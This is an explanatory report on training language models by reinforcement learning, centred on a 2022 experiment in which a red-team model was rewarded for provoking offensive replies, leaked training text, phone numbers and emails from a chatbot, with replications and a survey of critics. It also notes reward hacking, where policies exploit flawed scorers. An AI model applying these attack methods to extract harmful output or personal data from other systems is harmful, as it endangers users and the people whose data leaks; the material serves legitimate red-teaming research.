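# Training language models by reinforcement learning with red-team agents and critics

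## Imitation, reward and reinforcement learning in language models

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of human writing. They can then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a critic scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The critic may be a classifier, an ordinary computer program or a second language model. Critics can reward good answers, but they can also be used for red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model fail. A red-team agent is a language model that writes such inputs. In 2022, researchers trained one by rewarding it whenever a classifier detected a failure in the replies of another model, called the target.

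### Prediction as imitation

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to text that people wrote. At each position in a document, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The procedure never uses text that the model wrote itself, so it provides no information on whether the model's own sentences are true, useful or even on topic.

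A language model trained only to predict text is good at continuing documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model of this kind. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then went on, as a web page might, with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray search query and some calendar facts about 2009.

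Supervised fine-tuning narrows what the model imitates. Developers collect examples of the output they want, often written by paid workers (labelers), and continue the same next-token training on those examples alone. This helps a great deal with format, but the model is still copying. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, since both are departures from the example. The objective also pushes the model to match every example, including bad ones. In training the model continues a person's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead it into situations the examples never covered.

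### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning looks for behavior that makes a number, the reward, large on average. The rule that produces the behavior is called the policy. A language model is already a policy, because it gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a given prompt $x$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way, with a reward $r(x, y)$ for each pair of prompt and output and the aim of raising its expected value, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, over outputs sampled from the policy.

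In a video game, the policy acts thousands of times and the world changes after each action. Reinforcement learning for language models usually has a much simpler setup. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) uses an environment that presents one prompt, takes one response, returns one reward and stops. All the tokens in the response share that reward.

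The standard way to learn from it is the policy gradient. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the same article and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, and these differences are the advantages. The update then makes the first summary more probable, leaves the second alone, and makes the other two less probable, the last one most strongly. After many thousands of such steps on different prompts, the policy has moved toward whatever the high-scoring outputs had in common. For a whole output, the estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ is

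$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\hat A\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable and $\hat A$ is the advantage.

This formula is nearly the same as the one for supervised fine-tuning. If a text that a person wrote replaces the sampled $y$, and $\hat A$ is always 1, the expression becomes the imitation update. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and the weight on that text varies with the score. Because the weight can be negative, training can also move the model away from a text, while imitation only moves it toward its examples.

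Research on red-team agents and critics repeatedly uses three algorithms built on this update. They differ mainly in how they obtain the "average" and in how large a step they allow.

- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) takes its baseline from a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come; it is the synchronous form of a method from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
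- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, normally uses a value function too, but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, for instance 20%, in one round of updates.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath project of 2024, has no value function and uses the average score of several outputs to the same prompt as the baseline, much as in the four-summary example.

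The "critic" in "actor-critic" is the value function, which predicts the reward, whereas the critic that scores outputs determines the reward.

PPO performed much worse without its limit on step size in tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit at 20% and −0.39 with no limit. The second average was lowered by one task on which training left the policy worse than random. GRPO saves memory by dropping the value function, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). But if every output in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). According to Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations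 of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, recent systems trained for reasoning often use GRPO or a relative of it, while PPO is still used because a value function can assign credit to individual tokens.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Raising the reward and nothing else tends to wreck a language model. Most projects that followed Ziegler and colleagues have therefore used some version of this objective:

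$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is the model that training started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. The divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\rho(y \mid x)\right)$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the starting model rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

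Without the reward term, the best policy is the starting model, and without the KL penalty, the policy can drift to any string that scores well. Ziegler and colleagues tried training without the penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, and got continuations built from fragments such as "easily easily easily". The classifier had been trained on real product reviews, so its scores meant little on text so unlike them. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. It is also meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, a purpose Stiennon and colleagues also describe. In Ziegler's style experiments, where the labelers judged only style, the penalty was also there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

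How strong the pull is can be worked out, since the objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with its outputs reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes an output about 2.7 times as probable relative to other outputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the factor is about 22,000. They scaled the reward so that one point was one standard deviation across the starting model's outputs, so even a modestly higher score would make an output far more probable at the optimum. Actual training stops well short of this optimum. In their sentiment experiment, a sizable gap remained after two million samples.

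Because $\rho$ stays in the formula, an output that the starting model almost never produces needs a very large reward to become common.

Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the objective for next-token prediction on the original training text, because reinforcement learning had reduced their model's performance on public benchmarks.

A bug in Ziegler's project showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the policy close to natural language while pushing it toward the lowest-rated content. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the policy wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt. Reinforcement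 learning trains a model to increase whatever reward it is given, and red-team training uses this deliberately by rewarding an agent when another model fails.

### How human comparisons became a reward

Nobody can write down $r(x, y)$ for most of what people want from text, but people can usually recognize the better of two summaries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns a reward from such judgments. The method predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. They considered direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive", since training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of play. Instead they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. They then trained the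 policy on that network's predictions, using A2C for the Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the tasks.

The network that predicts the preferences is a reward model. Its usual form ties the reward to the chance that a person prefers one output over another:

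$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Training fits $r$ to the recorded choices, and afterwards it can score outputs that no person has seen.

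Ziegler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human comparisons to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with mixed results. For continuing stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred the results to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The policy probably learned to copy because labelers worked quickly, and checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

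Stiennon and colleagues responded with better data. They trained their labelers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often the labelers agreed with the researchers (77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves). A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data then beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size with only supervised fine-tuning did so in 43%. The gain is large, but the researchers could not afford the obvious control of spending the same labor on writing good examples to imitate.

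Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. They trained InstructGPT in the order that became standard: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then PPO against that reward model with a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had been trained only by imitation.

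Collecting human comparisons takes a lot of labor. The dataset for the 2020 summaries took thousands of labeler hours, plus a good deal of the researchers' own time, for one task. InstructGPT needed a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons. The labeling also has to continue after the first batch, because a policy that has changed writes kinds of text the reward model never saw. Reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than people can supply directly. Ziegler's policies trained on two million outputs each, with at most 60,000 human labels, which makes any automatic source of reward attractive. Later systems have replaced the human comparisons with a language model's judgments, or have used no learned judgment at all where a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code.

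However, automatic scores had a visible drawback from the start. One policy in the 2019 experiments got its reward entirely from the classifier of product reviews. When labelers compared its cheerful story continuations with those of the policy trained on 5,000 human choices, they preferred the latter 77% of the time.

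## The 2022 experiment with a red-team model and a classifier

In February 2022, the AI company DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which Perez, Huang and colleagues used a classifier to reward a language model for provoking offensive replies from a chatbot. A classifier can be good at spotting insults even if it is a poor guide to good storytelling.

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind were concerned about failures such as that of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft took it down within 16 hours, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Developers usually looked for such failures by paying people to write test questions, which was expensive and limited how many questions they could try. The DeepMind team wanted a language model to write hundreds of thousands of questions instead.

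### The agent, the target and the classifier

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers used a hand-written introduction to instruct it to answer as a polite and inclusive assistant. The red-team agent was also Gopher, with a different introduction. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the researchers fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. That dataset contains conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, with labels for the offensive utterances.

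In each round, the agent writes a question, the target writes one reply, and the classifier reads both and returns the probability that the reply is offensive. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The classifier needs to read the question because a reply such as "yes, definitely" may be harmless or offensive depending on the question. The researchers got poor accuracy from existing classifiers that ignored the conversation, while their own classifier agreed with the dataset's labels 84.5% of the time.

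The procedure only needs to send the target text and score its replies, without access to its internals, so it would work on any chatbot that accepts questions. The experiment deliberately used Gopher as both the agent and the target, because an agent built from the same model as the target is likely to have learned about the same things. If the target has memorized somebody's email address, the agent may well generate a question about that person.

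### Four ways of producing questions

The researchers compared four methods, which make increasingly heavy use of the classifier's score.

**Zero-shot generation** uses the classifier's score only to count failures. The researchers gave Gopher a one-line opening that introduced a list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued the text. They cut each continuation at the first question mark, discarded any that had none, and repeated this until they had half a million different questions. Although the opening didn't ask for anything provocative, the classifier marked the target's replies to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%) as offensive.

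**Stochastic few-shot generation** uses the score to choose five of the zero-shot questions as examples, places them in the agent's prompt, and has the agent continue the list. The chance of picking a question is proportional to $e^{p/T}$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the reply to that question and $T$ is 0.1. A question with $p = 0.9$ is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with $p = 0.1$. The method doesn't change the agent's parameters.

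**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the classifier's score as a filter. The researchers kept the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies, set aside a tenth of them for validation, and trained the agent to imitate the rest, about 16,600 questions. They made only one pass through the examples so that the agent's questions would stay varied. Each question counted equally, whether its reply scored just above the 0.5 threshold or far above it.

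**Reinforcement learning** starts from the fine-tuned agent and turns the score into a reward. The agent writes new questions, the target answers them, and each update makes the better-scoring questions more probable. Because the agent receives scores for its own questions as it changes, it can move on to questions that were rare or absent in the first half million. The supervised method uses only scores for questions that the original Gopher wrote before training began.

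### The reward in numbers

In the notation used so far, $x$ was a prompt and $y$ the policy's output. In this experiment the policy writes the question $x$, and the target writes the reply $y$. If $p$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, the reward for the question is

$$r = -\log(1 - p)$$

The agent's reward rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. It is 0.05 for a reply that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless ($p = 0.05$), 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 3.0 at $p = 0.95$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.99$. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore adds 1.6 to the reward, while turning a harmless reply into a borderline one, from 0.05 to 0.5, adds only 0.64.

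Text without a question mark gets a reward of −3, whatever the target replies. Without this rule, the reward wouldn't require the agent to ask a question. The penalty is as large as the reward for a reply with $p = 0.95$. A question that leads to a harmless exchange scores close to zero, so it still earns more than text without a question mark.

The researchers trained the agent with A2C. Suppose the value function predicts a reward of 0.5. A question that draws a reply with $p = 0.95$ then has an advantage of +2.5, and the update makes it more probable. One that draws a reply with $p = 0.05$ has an advantage of −0.45 and becomes a little less probable. Text without a question mark has an advantage of −3.5 and becomes much less probable. The target samples its replies, so the same question can earn 3.0 on one occasion and almost nothing on the next, and training raises the average reward.

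Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, told Filan in a July 2022 podcast interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that DeepMind already had code for training language models on human preferences. For the red-team agent, the researchers replaced the reward model with a calculation in which the target answers the agent's question and the classifier scores the reply. As far as Irving remembered, the code needed no other changes except a little tuning.

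### The weight on staying close

The starting model for the KL penalty is the supervised fine-tuned agent. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 divides the training loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, between the penalty and the reward:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{KL} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{A2C loss}$$

A lower $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty. The researchers tried 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

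The small difference between these settings has a large effect. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so choosing $\alpha$ is equivalent to setting the earlier coefficient $\beta$ to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.67 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$. If two questions are equally likely under the starting model, and one has an average reward of 3 and the other a reward of zero, the ideal policy makes the first about 90 times as probable as the second at $\alpha = 0.4$ and about 1,100 times as probable at $\alpha = 0.3$. The real figures will differ because actual training stops short of the ideal and the researchers also rescaled the value function during training.

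### The results, and the word "invisible"

Perez and colleagues measured how often the target's replies were offensive and how repetitive the questions were. Their main measure of repetition, Self-BLEU, compares each question with 1,000 others from the same method and records the closest overlap in wording, so a high value means many questions are worded alike. The last row of the table gives results for 2,598 opening questions that people wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

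| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
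| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent drew offensive replies more than eleven times as often as the zero-shot questions did. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" and asked, in different ways, what the other speaker would do if nobody could see them.

The agent had found a real weakness in the chatbot. "Invisibility" was among the phrases that often appeared in offensive replies, and the classifier marked 46.3% of the replies containing it as offensive. In the published examples, the chatbot says it wants to spy on people or get away with things. The agent had little reason to leave this topic, because its objective is an average, which is highest when it asks the highest-scoring question every time. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) starts from the same kind of objective and describes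 the same result, which researchers call mode collapse. Only the KL penalty counteracts it, and that penalty compares the agent with its starting model rather than comparing the agent's questions with one another. Later methods, such as the one in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), add a reward for novelty.

The 42.3% therefore measures how often one line of questioning works and is a poor guide to how many different faults the chatbot has. A developer could probably eliminate most of these offensive replies by correcting the chatbot's answers about invisibility. None of the three settings gave both a high success rate and varied questions. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the rate of offensive replies and nearly halved the share of unique three-word sequences. Perez and colleagues recommend combining several methods, using those that produce varied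 questions for coverage and those with high success rates to imitate a determined attacker.

### Compared with people

The questions generated by reinforcement learning at $\alpha = 0.4$ drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human questions did, and they were slightly more repetitive. The comparison favors the agent because it had trained against this target, while the people had written their questions for other chatbots.

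The agents' questions were more polite than the human ones, more than a third of which were offensive. At $\alpha = 0.3$, only 18.9% of the agents' questions were offensive but 42.3% of the replies were, so at least 23% of the questions were inoffensive and still drew an offensive reply. Such failures matter to developers because ordinary users can run into them. The agents also reached topics that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never occur in the human dataset.

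A test with a smaller agent makes the case for reinforcement learning look weaker. The researchers repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and lowered $T$ to 0.001, so that almost all the examples in the prompt were highly successful. This drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. The rate nearly matched that of reinforcement learning at $\alpha = 0.4$, with far more varied questions and no training of the agent, although 36.1% of the questions were offensive. Only reinforcement learning drew offensive replies much more often, and it did so with repetitive questions.

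### Detectors that are ordinary programs

Perez and colleagues define the scorer as anything that takes a question and a reply and estimates whether the reply is harmful, so it doesn't have to be a neural network. One of their examples is a short program that looks for social security numbers, and they tested several programs of this sort.

One program checked whether the target chatbot was reciting its training data by flagging any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. It flagged 1,709 of the replies to the half million zero-shot questions. In 821 of these, the passage occurred exactly once in the training data, so the chatbot could evidently repeat text from a single document.

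Other programs looked for contact details by matching patterns of digits and characters. The agent wrote 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained a phone number. Most of the 2,790 different numbers were probably made up, but 479 appeared in the training data, including around 200 helplines for suicide, poisoning and other matters. The chatbot sometimes gave out helplines in the wrong context, and it presented some rare numbers as its own. Another 11,683 replies contained email addresses, and 749 different addresses from these replies were in the training data. The program that looked for home addresses found one match, which was apparently made up.

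The researchers also scored sets of replies, to find bias that no single reply would show. They put many groups of people into the same questions and compared how often the replies about each group were offensive. The chatbot spoke well of Jainists and Sufi Muslims and often offensively about white men, which the researchers attributed to the wording of its introduction. They also had the agent and the target hold conversations of up to 16 turns, and the share of offensive replies tended to rise as a provocative conversation went on.

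The researchers used these programs to find failures but did not train an agent on them. They could have, because the policy gradient requires only a number for each output, and they suggest doing so for leaked training data. Training would need a different reward formula because a program that answers yes or no gives $p = 1$ or $p = 0$, and $-\log(1-p)$ is infinite at $p = 1$. The reward could instead be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

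### Which model learned

Reinforcement learning changed only the red-team agent, which learned to provoke offensive replies from the target chatbot. The target and the classifier were frozen, meaning that their parameters stayed fixed. The target therefore did not learn better behavior from the classifier, and it was just as easy to provoke afterwards. The developers gained a list of the target's failures and an agent that could provoke more of them.

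Perez and colleagues suggest repairing the target in a separate step, by blocking phrases that are common in offensive replies, removing the training documents that the target quotes, adding an example of good behavior to its prompt, or training it to make the bad replies less probable. Some faults were easy to trace. For example, a joke about dyslexic people that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in its training data. The researchers left it to future work to train the agent and the target together, so that the target's defenses would improve as the agent found new attacks.

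Irving saw the experiment as a step toward debate, a proposed method in which two models argue and a human judges the result. Debate relies on self-play, where models improve by competing with each other. In full self-play both sides learn, but the experiment trained only the attacker and kept the target frozen. Irving told Filan that this was a "very primitive" case of self-play, but that it had worked on the first attempt.

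### How far to trust the classifier

Every rate of offensive replies in the table is based on the classifier's labels, and the same classifier supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. If the agent had learned to draw harmless replies that the classifier mistook for offensive ones, those replies would also have counted toward the 42.3%.

The researchers found that the classifier systematically overrated how offensive the agents' questions were, rating them offensive 3.5 times as often as the target's replies. In the conversations it was trained on, the person trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so the first, third and fifth utterances were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the others. The classifier had learned to associate those positions with offensive language. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, which made the question the second utterance,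 the share of questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. The mistake did not affect the reward, which depended on the replies, but it shows that a classifier can be accurate on its own dataset for reasons that have little to do with what it is supposed to detect.

If the classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise treating its output as a list of candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider missed failures worse, since nobody will look at a reply that the classifier passed. Developers can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more failures, but this also produces more false alarms. A classifier for one kind of harm, such as hate speech, will also miss other kinds entirely, such as misinformation.

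Filan suggested to Irving that the whole scheme depended on a good detector. Irving disagreed, saying that the detector only has to avoid missing too much, because the system can cut an enormous number of questions down to a short list and people can then discard the false alarms. Filan pointed out that a detector that flagged everything would meet that requirement. Irving replied that the method belonged in a larger system with other tools. In the team's later work, people labeled the failures that the agents found, and the team used those labels to train a better classifier.

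Irving's answer works well for zero-shot questions, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time, but less well for reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for false alarms will learn to produce more of them, and reviewers may eventually receive little else.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw this happen in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. In a control run, they trained an agent to draw false statements from GPT-3, using a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The classifier rated as false 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements and 95% of its replies to the trained agent, but those replies showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. They were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, which the classifier could label only as true or false. In the main experiment, the reward came from a classifier trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which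 people had labeled as true, false or neither. With that reward, the agent steered GPT-3 toward topics associated with political misinformation. The 2022 classifier was trained on other chatbots' conversations, so it risked the same kind of mismatch, though its task of detecting offensive language was easier.

Casper and colleagues also question whether finding failures in advance adds much, since a developer with a classifier that already recognizes them could use it to filter the chatbot's replies. This is a fair objection to treating the success rate as the result. But filtering bad replies wouldn't have shown the DeepMind team that the chatbot goes along with almost any hypothetical, or that one joke appears hundreds of times in the training data. The team learned what to fix from these findings.

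### Replications on smaller models

Few outside groups could run a model of Gopher's size. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated all four methods with GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) as the agent and the chatbot BlenderBot as the target. It used PPO instead of A2C and multiplied the reward by three. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, and few-shot questions 14.7%.

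The result of reinforcement learning depended largely on the agent it started from. Training raised the rate of successful questions from 3.71% to only 4.15% when it started from an agent fine-tuned on successful zero-shot questions, but from 42.05% to 68.91% when it started from one fine-tuned on successful few-shot questions. A policy learns only from the outputs it samples, so an agent that rarely asks successful questions gets few high rewards to learn from.

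The higher figure came with the same defect as in 2022. One sexual word appeared in 83% of the lines the agent wrote. The word was already frequent in the few-shot questions, and training on them made it more frequent. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that small models follow the same trends as Gopher without matching its results. They warned that an agent that writes so much sexual content is no use for finding racial or gender bias.

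In other runs, the agent collapsed onto prompts that didn't work. Casper and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, normally with a reward for varied prompts. Their agent got toxic text from a larger GPT-2 model 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. When they removed that reward, the agent wrote strings made up almost entirely of two common words, and none of the replies were toxic. In the experiment on GPT-3, removing it led the agent to produce the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. The repetition in 2022 was therefore not specific to Gopher or to one chatbot's replies about invisibility.

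Training the target at the same time does not seem to stop the attacks from becoming repetitive. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the target delayed this, but by the 24th round the agents facing a changing target were as repetitive as the others.

Researchers still use the basic loop, with newer parts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an agent with 8 billion parameters by GRPO. It replaces the classifier for one kind of harm with a judge, a language model that grades the target's reply against written criteria. Another model writes the criteria for each goal, and the agent receives one of three possible rewards. Researchers can therefore change what counts as a failure by writing a new description instead of labeling a new dataset.

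## What counts as a critic

In this report, a critic is any model or program that gives an output the score that training tries to increase. This definition includes neural networks, short programs and language models with written instructions, because the policy gradient works the same way with scores from any of them.

On this definition, the same model can be a critic in one procedure and not in another. Perez and colleagues' classifier was a critic while it rewarded the red-team agent, but not when they used it to count offensive replies to the zero-shot questions, because no model was learning from those scores.

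Besta and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a language model's judgments in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model takes the place of human labelers in choosing between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on its choices. The reward model is then the critic. In the "direct" form, the language model is itself the critic and scores the policy's outputs during training.

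### Programs, models and the value function

Six kinds of program or model either serve as critics or go by that name in the literature.

| | Takes in | Puts out | Learned from | Changes while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | An output, often with a known answer or a set of tests | Usually 0 or 1 | Nothing; people write the rules | No |
| Classifier | An output, sometimes with its prompt | The probability of a category, such as "offensive" | Labeled examples | Usually not |
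| Reward model | A prompt and a finished output | One number with no fixed scale | Comparisons or ratings | Usually not |
| Judge | Instructions, a prompt and one or more outputs | Words and a mark or a choice | General text and instruction-following, sometimes examples of judging | Usually not |
| Writer of critiques | A prompt and an output | An account of what is wrong | As for a judge, sometimes with training to find errors | Depends on the method |
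| Value function | A prompt and an unfinished output | A prediction of the reward still to come | The policy's own outputs and their rewards | Yes, along with the policy |

The simplest critic is a fixed program. Besta and colleagues list exact matching of answers in mathematics, unit tests for code, and formal proof checking. Training with such critics is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program itself needs no labelled training data, but this method only works where a rule can determine whether an output is right.

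Classifiers and reward models can have almost identical architectures. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs a score. The two differ in their training data. A classifier learns from single labeled examples, so a score of 0.95 from an offensiveness classifier means a 95% chance that the reply is offensive. A reward model usually learns from pairs of replies, and its scores are only meaningful relative to each other.

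Critics also differ in how much text each score covers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish scores for whole outputs, steps and single tokens. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and is trained on steps that people or programs have labelled. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, but it outputs a probability of success at every token because developers label every token in a solution with that final result. A correct step may not lead to a correct answer, so a process reward model may score the step highly while an outcome reward model assigns the solution a low probability of success.

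### Scores from comparisons

The logistic formula that ties rewards to human preferences comes from the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each answer a hidden strength $s > 0$ and sets the chance that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ to its share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the score can take any value. Rewriting the fraction in terms of scores gives the logistic formula, which uses only the difference between the two scores. If a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, their strengths are $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the first answer has a $7.39/9.04 \approx 82\%$ chance of being preferred.

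The training loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labeler preferred the first answer and 1.70 if the labeler preferred the second, so a confident wrong prediction changes the reward model much more than a confident correct one.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show that an answer is good. Labelers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. This mostly doesn't matter for reinforcement learning, which subtracts a baseline for the prompt before updating the policy. It is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to block every answer below a fixed standard, and a classifier is a more natural tool for that task.

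### Reading a reward from a judge

A judge produces text, so somebody has to decide how to get a number out of it. The obvious way is to ask for a mark from 1 to 5 and read the digit. But the judge is a language model, and before it writes the digit it gives a probability to each possible mark. If it puts 0.1 on a 3, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, the reward can be the average:

$$r = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.2$$

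Sampling a mark instead would return 3, 4 or 5 at random, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around the same average. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, a common trick that Lambert mentions, removes the randomness by always taking the most likely mark, but it also discards information. A second answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for marks 3, 4 and 5 would average 3.8, but its most likely mark would still be 4. The two answers would then tie, and GRPO gets no signal from a group of tied answers.

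Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a mark. The probabilities then depend on the reasoning the judge happened to write, so a second attempt could yield a different average. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that early judges of this kind took the reward from the probabilities of particular tokens, while developers of more recent ones use reinforcement learning to train the judge to write a score directly.

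### What an output is worth and what the policy will earn

Besta and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "critic" for the value function. A reward model scores a finished output. A value function takes an unfinished output $y_{<t}$ and predicts what the current policy $\pi$ will earn if it carries on from there:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{<t}\right]$$

Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1, and a solution is correct so far but half finished. Its value is 0.9 for a strong policy that would complete it correctly nine times in ten, and 0.2 for a weak policy that would succeed twice in ten. The completed solution, if correct, earns a reward of 1 whichever policy wrote it.

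Developers usually freeze the reward model so that the policy has a stable objective. They keep training the value function because each policy update changes how often the policy succeeds from a given point.

Errors in a reward model and errors in a value function also have different consequences. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long answers. If the value function overrates them instead, the baseline is wrong and the updates become noisier, but the policy is still trained toward the same reward. Shan and colleagues use this argument to explain why value functions are less open to reward hacking. The argument holds exactly when the advantage is the final reward minus a prediction made before the policy chose its next words. Many PPO setups also include later predictions in the advantage, and errors in those can bias the update.

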